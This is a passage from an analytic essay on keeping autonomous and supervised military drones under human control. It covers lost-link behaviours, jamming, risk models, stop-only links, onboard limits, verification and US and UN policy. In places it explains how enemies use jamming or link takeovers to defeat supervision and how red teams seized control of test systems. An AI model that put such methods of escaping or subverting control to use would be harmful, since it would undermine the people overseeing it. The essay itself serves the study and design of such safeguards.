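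A drone that loses its link can also return to base. This saves the aircraft but depends on its navigation, and the drone may have to cross its own side's air defences while unable to communicate. The return program can fail too. In August 2010 an unarmed US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and, because of a software problem, did not follow its programmed procedure. The New York Times reported that it flew into restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control about half an hour later. In September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own armed Reaper drones over northern Afghanistan because it had stopped responding and was about to leave the country's airspace.

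A third behaviour is to continue to a target that a person has already approved. General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO commander, told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine's more sophisticated sea drones work much like this. A person tells the drone which ship to lock on to, and the drone then carries out the attack by itself, using preprogrammed evasive manoeuvres.

The situation can change dangerously after the approval. Breedlove's own example of what such weapons do badly is noticing a bus full of schoolchildren about to pass the target. This risk grows the longer the weapon operates without a link. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers its last 500 metres in 25 seconds, which leaves little time for a bus to appear. If the link fails an hour before the attack, the approval may be badly out of date.

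Finally, the weapon can keep selecting new targets, which makes it fully autonomous. The military gets the most use from the weapon this way, but the potential for damage is also greatest.

Designers can combine these behaviours. A drone might finish an attack if it is within 500 metres of an approved target when the link fails, and otherwise hold fire and fly home.

### Jamming as a way to give orders

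An enemy who knows how a weapon behaves when it loses its link can trigger that behaviour by jamming the link. Jamming is much easier than taking over the link because it doesn't require a key or password.

If drones hold fire when they lose contact with their operator, an enemy can stop their attack by jamming them. If they fly home, the enemy can use jamming to clear the sky before moving its launchers, and may learn where the base is by watching which way they go. If they continue to approved targets, jamming prevents the operator from calling off an attack. An enemy might want that if civilians have just arrived at the target and a massacre would embarrass the attacker.

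The worst case is a drone that selects new targets after losing its communications link. An enemy who jams the link decides when and where the drone becomes fully autonomous, and could choose a moment when it is near decoys or the operator's own troops.

In the Iranian engineer's disputed account of the RQ-170's capture, cutting the communications link also left the drone dependent on its navigation receiver.

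Keeping a drone's response to jamming secret helps only for a while, since an enemy can jam a few drones and watch what they do, or study the software in a wreck. Designers could make the response partly random, but then friendly troops couldn't predict it either.

Jamming can also make other attacks more effective. An enemy who has found a marking that makes a drone mistake an ambulance for a launcher would want to jam the link just before the drone sees the marking, so that the operator cannot correct the mistake. A link that works on 90 percent of flights might therefore still fail on nearly every flight where the operator is needed.

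### The American rule

The United States used to have a rule specifically for lost communications links. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required designers to ensure that, after "degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed craft would not select and attack targets that nobody had chosen beforehand.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not include that rule. Its nearest equivalent is a more general requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons complete their attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

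This does not require a supervised drone to stop when its link fails. If it is inside its permitted area and has two hours of permitted flying time left, it can apparently keep attacking. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the limit on area was new in 2023 and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A drone that loses its link may therefore do less damage than it could have under the old text, but no one is required to be able to contact it while it stays within its limits.

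The removal of the 2012 rule may also matter less than it seems. The rule was attached to an exemption that let semi-autonomous weapons avoid review by senior officials. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption. Senior officials would normally have to approve it before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

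The definitions in the 2023 text point towards a stricter standard. The Pentagon counts jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and its definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators can end an engagement in time even when the weapon has failed. Read literally, this means a drone that keeps attacking when an enemy jams its only link would not qualify as supervised. But the drafters also wrote that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so they did not intend weapons to hold fire at every sign of failure.

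The 2023 directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update due by 3 September, but on 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the directive as in force. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Gallego credited the directive with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". He asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement.

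### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how often an enemy can break a drone's link. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), a report for RUSI, a British defence institute, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and named Russian electronic warfare as a major reason. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), they estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilots' skill.

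Neither figure measures jamming alone, because drones also crash, break down and get shot down. Pilots steered most of these drones by video, so jamming a drone usually meant losing it. A supervised drone that flies itself could survive the same jamming, but its supervisor would lose contact with it just as a pilot would.

Both sides have responded partly by adding terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the screen, and onboard software then steers the last stretch without needing the link. This helps because the radio signal tends to be weakest near the target, where the drone flies low and the defenders have their jammers.

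Kateryna Bondar reported in a March 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need almost seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it.

These rates are wartime claims that have not been tested in a controlled trial. Crews may have used the better drones on easier targets, and the people who make and buy them have reasons to be optimistic. The rates also do not show how often the software drifted from the marked vehicle to another beside it, which would be the most important failure here. Still, if the gain is even half as large as claimed, armies have a very strong reason to let drones finish attacks alone.

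A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous because a person still chooses the target. Without a link, it can only continue to a target that has already been approved. After its attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, Ukraine's security service described drones doing this over a longer stretch of flight. It said that some lost their signal and switched to software that followed a preplanned route to the designated aircraft.

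Katola reported in August 2026 that a Russian drone chose its own target and killed three people. This suggests that at least one side has used drones that can keep selecting targets when nobody can communicate with them.

#### Keeping the supervisor on a cable

Fibre-optic drones carry video and commands as light through a glass fibre, so radio jamming does not affect them. The pilot keeps a sharp picture until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill or inside a building, where radio control often fails. Russian forces began using these drones widely in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed.

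The main drawbacks of fibre-optic drones are limited range and added weight. The drone carries the spool, and many have had between 10 and 20 kilometres of fibre, although some carry much more. With a heavier spool, the drone can carry less explosive. The fibre can also snag on a tree or snap, so even these drones need a programmed response to losing the link.

A fibre-optic cable suits a one-way attack by a single drone. Fifty drones patrolling an area for hours would tangle their cables, and no drone could trail one for a thousand kilometres. For long flights, Russia has turned to mesh networks like those over Kyiv that Moroziuk described. If an enemy jams one path, a message may get through by another. But a mesh network also gives the enemy more transmitters to detect.

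Armies are now planning for many more such weapons. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems across the American military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported the announcement and an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The estimate leaves little doubt about the military value of drones, but it does not show how many of them stayed under control.

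### When a shared network fails

Links can also fail far from the battlefield, because many units depend on the same commercial network. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat, the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

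The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically. This lost-link behaviour is sensible for a wind turbine, which does little harm if nobody watches it for a few days, but an armed drone that kept operating could do a great deal of harm.

On 24 July 2025, Starlink, the satellite network on which Ukraine's army relies heavily, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Its owner, SpaceX, blamed internal software that runs the core network, not an attack. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said Starlink was down along the entire front. According to Reuters, he also said that units had carried out combat missions without a video feed and that the army needed to diversify its communications.

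Both were common-cause failures. A jammer usually affects the drones near it, but a fault in a shared network can cut off every supervisor at once, including those far from any enemy. An army with 500 supervised drones in the air would then have 500 fully autonomous weapons if the drones were programmed to select new targets when the link fails, or would lose the use of all of them if they were programmed to hold fire. A backup link helps only if it doesn't pass through the same network.

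### A simple model

A rough calculation can show when a link reduces risk and when it adds to it. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

- p is the chance per mission that a failure or compromise makes the weapon attack wrongly, counting only routes that supervised and fully autonomous designs share, such as software bugs and false navigation signals.
- q is the added chance that an enemy compromises the weapon through the link.
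- A is the chance that the link works when the operator needs it.
- D is the chance that an operator with a working link notices the problem and stops the weapon in time.

Assume that an enemy who takes over the link also blinds the operator, so nobody stops those attacks, and that a weapon which loses its link fights on. A fully autonomous weapon has a risk of p. With a supervisor, a shared problem does no harm if the link works and the operator acts in time, which has a chance of A × D. The rest of the shared risk remains, and the link adds its own:

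supervised risk = p(1 − AD) + q

This is less than p only if AD, the chance that supervision works, is greater than q/p, the risk that the link adds divided by the risk that exists without it.

Suppose p is 1 percent, q is 0.5 percent and D is 0.8, which is about how often the Duke volunteers recognized a real attack after a warning. If the link works 90 percent of the time, the supervised risk is 0.78 percent, so supervision removes about a fifth of the risk. If the link works half the time, the supervised risk is 1.1 percent, which is higher than the 1 percent risk without a supervisor. The two designs carry equal risk when the link works 62.5 percent of the time (A = 0.625).

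The operator's skill also limits how much supervision can help. If D were 0.5 in this example, even a link that never failed would only make the two designs equal.

#### Holding fire instead

Now suppose that the weapon holds fire whenever its link fails. Shared problems then cause a wrong attack only when the link works and the operator misses them:

risk when holding fire = pA(1 − D) + q

| Chance the link works | Supervised, fights on | Supervised, holds fire | Missions abandoned | Holds fire, risk per completed mission |
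|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.78% | 0.68% | 10% | 0.76% |
| 62.5% | 1.00% | 0.63% | 37.5% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 1.10% | 0.60% | 50% | 1.20% |

Measured per flight, holding fire makes the supervised weapon safer than the autonomous one in every row. It even seems to get safer as the link gets worse, but only because it attacks less often, and a weapon that never attacked would look safest by this measure.

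The last column accounts for this by dividing the risk by the share of missions the weapon completes. Any extra drone the army sends to make up for an abandoned mission adds another chance of a takeover. A supervised weapon whose link works half the time has a risk of 1.2 percent per completed mission, compared with 1 percent for an autonomous weapon. Supervision lowers the risk per completed mission only if the link works more than 62.5 percent of the time, the same threshold as before.

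Holding fire is an improvement if the army can accept fewer attacks, but not if it has to destroy a fixed number of targets. This result depends heavily on whether an enemy can take over a link that somebody is jamming. If the enemy can't, takeovers happen only on flights where the link works, and the risk per completed mission stays at 0.7 percent however bad the link is.

The table also leaves out the harm that results when a weapon does nothing.

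#### An enemy who jams at the right moment

The model treats A as if the link failed at random. Suppose instead that half of p comes from enemies who deceive the weapon while jamming its link, and that the link otherwise works 90 percent of the time. The operator can then correct only the other half. The remaining risk is 0.14 percent from ordinary failures, 0.5 percent from the combined attacks and 0.5 percent from takeovers, for a total of 1.14 percent. In this case, supervision does more harm than good, even though the link seems reliable. Holding fire whenever the link is down would stop the combined attacks and reduce the total to 0.59 percent.

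A military that estimates A from peacetime exercises may therefore get a misleading answer. Its estimate of how often operators notice attacks may be misleading too. The model also treats a takeover as no worse than a stray shot. Militaries have not published values for any of the four quantities, so the model can show which of them matter but not which design is safer.

### Four settings

When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn asked in Breaking Defense how risk and defensive value differ among an undersea drone that hunts submarines, a massive swarm and an armed robot dog. The model covers part of his question. In the table, p stays at 1 percent, and weapons are assumed to fight on when their links fail. The other values are guesses for each setting.

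| Setting | Link works (A) | Operator stops it in time (D) | Added risk from the link (q) | Supervised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended base, wired links | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.85% |
| Patrol drone under jamming | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 1.26% |
| Submarine vehicle | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Swarm | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5% | 1.29% |

#### A defended base

A gun that protects a base has the best link, since a short cable inside a guarded fence may connect it to its operator. Rockets arrive within seconds, so the operator has little time to step in and will stop few mistakes. Supervision still helps because the link adds almost no risk, and someone on the spot can cut the power if the software stops responding.

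Scharre explains that the 2012 directive exempted a supervised defensive weapon from senior review only if it was in the same place as the people it defended, who could shut it down by hand. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered weapons located elsewhere that defend a base over a network, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

This may make a base much easier to defend, because the guns can stand where the threat is. But suppose that with a radio network the link works 90 percent of the time and the added risk rises to 0.3 percent. The operator still stops only one mistake in five when the link works, so the supervised risk rises from 0.85 to 1.12 percent. Supervision now slightly increases the risk instead of slightly reducing it, even though the weapon and the operator are the same.

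#### A drone under jamming

A patrol drone has almost the opposite problem. It moves slowly between targets, so an operator with a clear view could stop most repeated mistakes, but jamming along a front line often blocks that view. In the table, supervision makes the drone more dangerous because it requires an exposed communications link and loses most of its benefit when the operator can't see.

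If the flight is short enough for a fibre-optic cable, the answer reverses. With a link that works 95 percent of the time and an added risk of 0.05 percent, the supervised risk falls to 0.29 percent. That is by far the best result for any of these weapons, because the weapon is slow and its link is hard to attack.

For longer flights, an army has to choose between letting the drone keep fighting and making it hold fire. The army has good reason to make it hold fire over a town, where a mistaken attack could kill many people, and less reason over open ground with only enemy vehicles. The commander can make this choice before each flight only if the designers have made the setting adjustable.

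#### A submarine vehicle

Seawater blocks most radio signals within a short distance. An underwater vehicle can use sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to an operator 15 kilometres away takes 10 seconds and the reply takes another 10. Underwater sound also carries little data. To exchange more, the vehicle has to come near the surface or raise an antenna, which may reveal its position.

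In the model, supervision makes almost no difference to a vehicle whose communications link rarely works. The link hardly helps the operator and gives an enemy few opportunities to exploit it. Calling the vehicle supervised would be misleading, because it is fully autonomous for most of its mission.

An underwater vehicle that follows a ship for hours can usually surface, send a picture and wait for approval, which would make it semi-autonomous. The operator would have minutes instead of seconds to decide, and a failed link would lead to a missed target rather than a wrong attack. However, the enemy might detect the vehicle, or the ship might escape. This option is much less useful against a torpedo, because the vehicle may have to respond at once.

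If the vehicle cannot ask for approval, its safety depends on its own software and on the limits that people set before launch.

#### A swarm

A swarm depends on links between its drones and to its operator. If an enemy jams the links between drones, they may lose track of one another's positions and targets even while the operator can still reach some of them. But a swarm can resist jamming better than a single drone, because a drone still in contact with the operator can relay a stop command to the others.

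The operator's ability to supervise is the harder problem. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems can recognize a mistake and intervene before it does harm. Military Times reports that she cited Ukraine as an example of AI shortening decisions from hours to minutes. There is little direct experience with swarms to test her concern. Breedlove told The Cipher Brief that he knew of nobody who had fought one, except perhaps Ukraine.

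A single value for D is also too simple, because the operator will probably miss one stray drone but is much more likely to notice a failure of the whole swarm. Suppose D is 0.1 for a stray drone and 0.9 for the whole swarm. If the link works 70 percent of the time, supervision prevents only 7 percent of stray-drone incidents but 63 percent of swarm-wide failures, which do far more damage.

A takeover of the link can also redirect the whole swarm, and the operator can't correct that. So for a swarm, the comparison is mainly between two rare disasters: a failure from a shared flaw that a supervisor could have stopped, and a takeover that the supervisor's link made possible. Jamming makes it more likely that a shared flaw goes unstopped, and it makes a takeover less likely only if an enemy has to leave the link open to use it.

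## Designs and rules for stopping a weapon safely

Supervised weapons differ so much from one another that comparing weapons with and without a supervisor, as supporters and critics of supervision tend to do, may be too coarse. Suppose one supervised drone accepts any order over its data link and carries 16 missiles, while another accepts only an order to stop, carries two missiles and shuts down after 20 minutes. An enemy who took over the first could do far more harm.

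Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, in which an operator can override the machine, from indirect control, in which people rely on its design and testing. They find that American policy focuses mainly on design. An enemy can't jam a limit built into a weapon, but the operator can't adjust that limit in flight.

### A link that can only stop the weapon

Engineers can give a weapon a receiver that responds only to an order to stop, and connect it to a switch that cuts power to the firing circuit. If the receiver shares nothing with the targeting computer, an enemy who breaks into the receiver can't use it to start an attack or move the search area.

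For decades, large rockets launched from American ranges have carried radio receivers that let a safety officer on the ground destroy the rocket but not steer it. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, its two boosters flew on out of control until the safety officer destroyed them by radio.

In the earlier model, the risk with a supervisor was p(1 − AD) + q, where q was the added risk of a takeover through the link. A stop-only link reduces q almost to zero. If p is 1 percent, the link works half the time and the operator catches 80 percent of problems, the risk falls from 1.1 percent to 0.6 percent. The risk can no longer exceed the fully autonomous weapon's 1 percent, however often the link fails.

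The operator still needs to see what the weapon is doing. A transmitter that accepts no incoming messages can send video without giving an enemy a channel to break into, although its signal may reveal where the weapon is. The operator also can't send useful orders, such as an update to the list of friendly positions, but a fully autonomous weapon can't receive those either.

An enemy might also want to send the stop command. If ten launchers share one secret key, a single message can stop all of them, which kept wrong shots to 30 in the earlier example. But an enemy who stole the key could disable all ten just before an air raid. Separate keys would prevent that, but if an operator had to stop the launchers one at a time, they would fire 75 missiles before the last one stopped.

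### Approval that expires

A link that carries only stop commands is useless if an enemy jams it when the operator needs to stop the weapon. Engineers can deal with this by letting the weapon attack only while it has a valid approval, which expires after a set time unless the operator renews it. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon must stop attacking when its current approval expires.

The hard part is choosing how long an approval should last. The table is based on the faulty launcher that carries 16 missiles and fires at a wrong target every 10 seconds. The calculations are for the case where one operator supervises 20 launchers, and the fault begins and the link fails just after a renewal.

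| Approval lasts | Wrong shots before it expires | Renewals per minute for 20 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | 40 |
| 1 minute | 6 | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 12 | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 16 (all) | 2 |

Approvals that expire unless an operator renews them suit a slow patrol drone much better than a fast gun. If a gun needed 40 renewals a minute, nobody could consider each one. The operator would press the button by reflex, or the army would have software send the renewals, which would show only that the control station was running.

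Even a slow renewal may not prove that anyone is paying attention. Trains have long used a similar device, a pedal or handle that the driver must keep pressed. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held the pedal in place. The train derailed on a curve, killing seven people, including the driver.

If a weapon holds fire when its link fails, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link for long enough, so a ship's crew under missile attack might reasonably refuse a gun that works this way.

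### Limits built into the weapon

Limits on time, area and ammunition reduce the damage a weapon can do, whatever has gone wrong with its targeting. If each of the ten faulty launchers had a counter that stopped it after four shots until someone reset it by hand, the launchers would fire 40 missiles at wrong targets when unsupervised, instead of 160. That is close to the 30 they fired when each had an alert operator. However, a launcher facing ten real missiles would also stop after four shots.

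Such limits predate computers. A 1907 Hague convention banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

The 1996 rules on land mines set exact limits. They belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. At least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

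The treaty's example of a backup is a battery that runs down. This safeguard is particularly good because no part has to work for it to take effect, and malware would have trouble preventing it. A drone similarly has to land when its fuel runs out, although it can do a lot of damage before then.

An enemy can defeat some limits more easily than others. An ammunition counter needs no information from outside the weapon, and a timer needs only a clock, which engineers can keep separate from satellite signals. An area limit depends on the weapon's estimate of its position, so the slow false drift described earlier could take a drone 600 metres outside its boundary while its estimated position stayed inside. All three limits fail if the targeting computer stores them and an intruder can change the stored values.

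A limit also has to stop the weapon quickly enough. Some rockets now carry a computer that destroys them, without waiting for an officer, if they leave a permitted corridor. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket began to tumble and its onboard system set off the explosives. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the rocket then took about 40 seconds to break up.

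### A simple monitor for a complex machine

Engineers can test a small program far more thoroughly than a large one. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a design that takes advantage of this. A complex controller runs the machine, with a simpler and more reliable one as a backup. If the complex controller is about to put the machine in a state from which the backup couldn't recover, a monitor switches control to the backup.

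On a drone, the simple controller might only be able to hold fire and fly home. The monitor has to act early, so the drone can't use all of its permitted area. Suppose the drone needs 200 metres to turn around and its calculated position may be wrong by up to 100 metres. The monitor must then turn it back 300 metres before the boundary. In a permitted area 2 kilometres square, that leaves a usable square of 1.4 kilometres, about half the area. In an area 10 kilometres square, 88 percent remains usable.

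The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at supersonic speed. His instructor, in another aircraft, noticed and radioed him to recover, but he couldn't respond. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. The instructor was supervising over a working radio link but had no way to control the student's aircraft. The Air Force credits the system with saving several other pilots.

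The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They made it wait until the last moment, when almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Operators would probably also switch off a monitor that often stopped a weapon without good reason.

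The ground an F-16 must avoid doesn't move and isn't disguised, and pulling up is nearly always safe when a crash is seconds away. A weapon's monitor has no comparable map of which lorries carry missiles. Nobody was falsifying the F-16's position or terrain map. Its record therefore shows that an automatic override can work reliably when the danger is simple to define, but not that it can withstand enemy interference.

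### Keeping an intruder out of the safeguards

All these measures depend on keeping an intruder in one part of the weapon from reaching the part that stops the weapon. DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012, tested ways to do this. It used formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Unlike testing, such a proof covers every possible input.

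*Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, Quanta Magazine, 2016) describes the best-known trial, which used Little Bird, an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. At the start of the project, a red team could take over the helicopter fairly easily. Engineers then rewrote important software and divided the onboard computer into sealed compartments. They gave the red team six weeks and access to one compartment, which handled less important functions such as the camera. The team could not break out of that compartment or disrupt the flight.

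Because the skilled attackers started with access to the machine's internal systems, the result suggests that a stop switch or ammunition counter could keep working even if an enemy took over a weapon's camera software.

However, proofs take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that verifying an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Better tools have since reduced the work, but engineers still usually verify only the small part that isolates the other programs from each other. Even that proof depends on assumptions, such as that the hardware works as described.

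A proof also can't show that the specification itself is right. Verified software will still process a false navigation signal or an image of a misleading sign. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what a missile launcher looks like in every camera image, so nobody can prove that a target classifier is correct. The helicopter trial tested whether attackers could take control of the aircraft, and the F-16 system is meant to prevent accidents. Neither tested whether a weapon would choose the right target or whether a supervisor would stop it in time.

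### Different software in different weapons

A military can limit common-cause failures by giving its weapons different software. Suppose it has 300 drones, and an enemy has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in any one program. If all the drones run the same program, the chance that the enemy can compromise all 300 is 10 percent. If each group of 100 runs a different program and flaws occur independently, that chance falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance that the enemy can compromise at least one group rises to about 27 percent.

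The average number of vulnerable drones is 30 in both cases, but varied software replaces a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent losses. That is a good trade if the whole fleet failing at once could lose a battle or start a war.

Flaws in separately written programs are not fully independent in practice, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on each of 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The programs were good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two tests, far more than chance would explain.

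Classifiers may share even more weaknesses, because developers often train them on the same pictures. The camouflage clothing described earlier worked, to varying degrees, against programs its makers had not designed it for. The military also has to test and repair every version, so on the same budget, three programs may each get a third of the attention one would have had.

### What the American directive requires

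The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 sets several requirements that these designs could help meet, but leaves most of the engineering to the designers. Testers must confirm that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. If the software later changes, they must check that the change has not weakened important safety features.

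Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. The operator's screens and controls must be easy for a trained person to understand, show the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules would address the kind of confusion over modes that probably led to the loss of the Hornet.

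The directive's rule on the time and area of an attack comes closest to requiring onboard limits. The directive doesn't require a stop-only link, a separate monitor or varied software. This flexibility is sensible because a torpedo and a base-defence gun need different safeguards, but it means the directive's effect depends heavily on the testers and the officials who review each weapon.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) suggests that the revision ordered in June could significantly change policy on autonomous warfare. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published the revision by early December 2026, so its effect on supervision is still unknown.

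The presidential memorandum that ordered the revision calls for the new directive to be consistent with a policy that military AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out an AI weapon that nobody can contact after launch, but the Pentagon might argue that it can monitor the results and correct the software between flights.

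The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would rule out a manufacturer's secret off switch but still allow the military to have its own. Removing the manufacturer's access would also close a route that an enemy could exploit.

Other Pentagon rules, in force since 8 September, deal with attacks and mistakes before software is delivered. People must review and approve AI-generated changes to code that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* adds that software must come with an inventory of its components, and that outside components need a risk assessment that covers possible foreign influence.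 A military can use the inventory to quickly identify which weapons contain a newly discovered flaw, but not to find flaws that are still unknown. The human reviewers may also face a version of the supervisor's problem if AI produces code faster than they can check it.

### Ten projects under review

Rules protect people only if those who build the weapons follow them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. Officials reported 378 uses of AI across the department as of February.

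GAO surveyed ten officials about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, but not all were weapons. Three officials said they did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which encourage such monitoring. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations.

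The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and are not binding rules. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so officials might reasonably not have known the later plans. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that a majority had taken at least initial steps towards oversight and applying the tenets. Ten selected projects can't show what proportion of the 378 have the same problems.

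Monitoring a project after deployment also differs from supervising a weapon in flight. Engineers who monitor a classifier might review its errors each week and notice that it has begun to fail in snow. They could do the same for a fully autonomous weapon by studying its recordings after it returns. A supervised weapon might have an operator watching every flight but nobody collecting the errors. A hidden trigger could then cause one incident after another, with each crew treating its own as an isolated fault.

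Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A council where officials could discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing problem and define the council's duties, but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

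### Congress and the new command

Congress may put more of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes draft rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack. They would also need fail-safes that enable manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how the weapons selected targets.

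These requirements go further than the directive's call for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition. If Congress applied them literally to every autonomous weapon, a sealed munition that nobody could contact would be illegal. A weapon that met them would need some kind of link, but the association's summary doesn't specify whether the link should be able to do more than stop the weapon.

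The draft would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If crews report near misses honestly, the database could fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence by showing how often supervisors succeed.

The committee's draft defence act would require the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft also encourages the military to acquire more autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The final act may not include these provisions.

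The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could affect testing sooner. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin operating by 1 October. Until then, according to the National Law Review, the office preparing the command will develop a way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. A separate task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment.

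When one organisation both tests and deploys a weapon, it can repair faults faster because the people who find them work closely with the people who use the weapon. But its testers have a reason to approve weapons the organisation wants to field. The Senate draft would raise a similar problem by giving a proposed robotics command its own authority over operational tests. In GAO's earlier reviews, testers took control of weapons without the operators noticing, which shows why testers need enough independence and time to attack a system properly.

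### The talks in Geneva

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but had not decided whether it should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

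The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

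A future agreement could affect supervised weapons as well as fully autonomous ones. Like the American definition, the one in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) would include a Phalanx in automatic mode. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, while the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people.

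These tests could give different results for the same weapon. A stop-only link and strict limits on area and ammunition would give people more control over a drone with an unreliable classifier, but they would not make its choice of targets easier to predict. A ban on unpredictable weapons might therefore cover this drone even if a ban on uncontrollable weapons did not.
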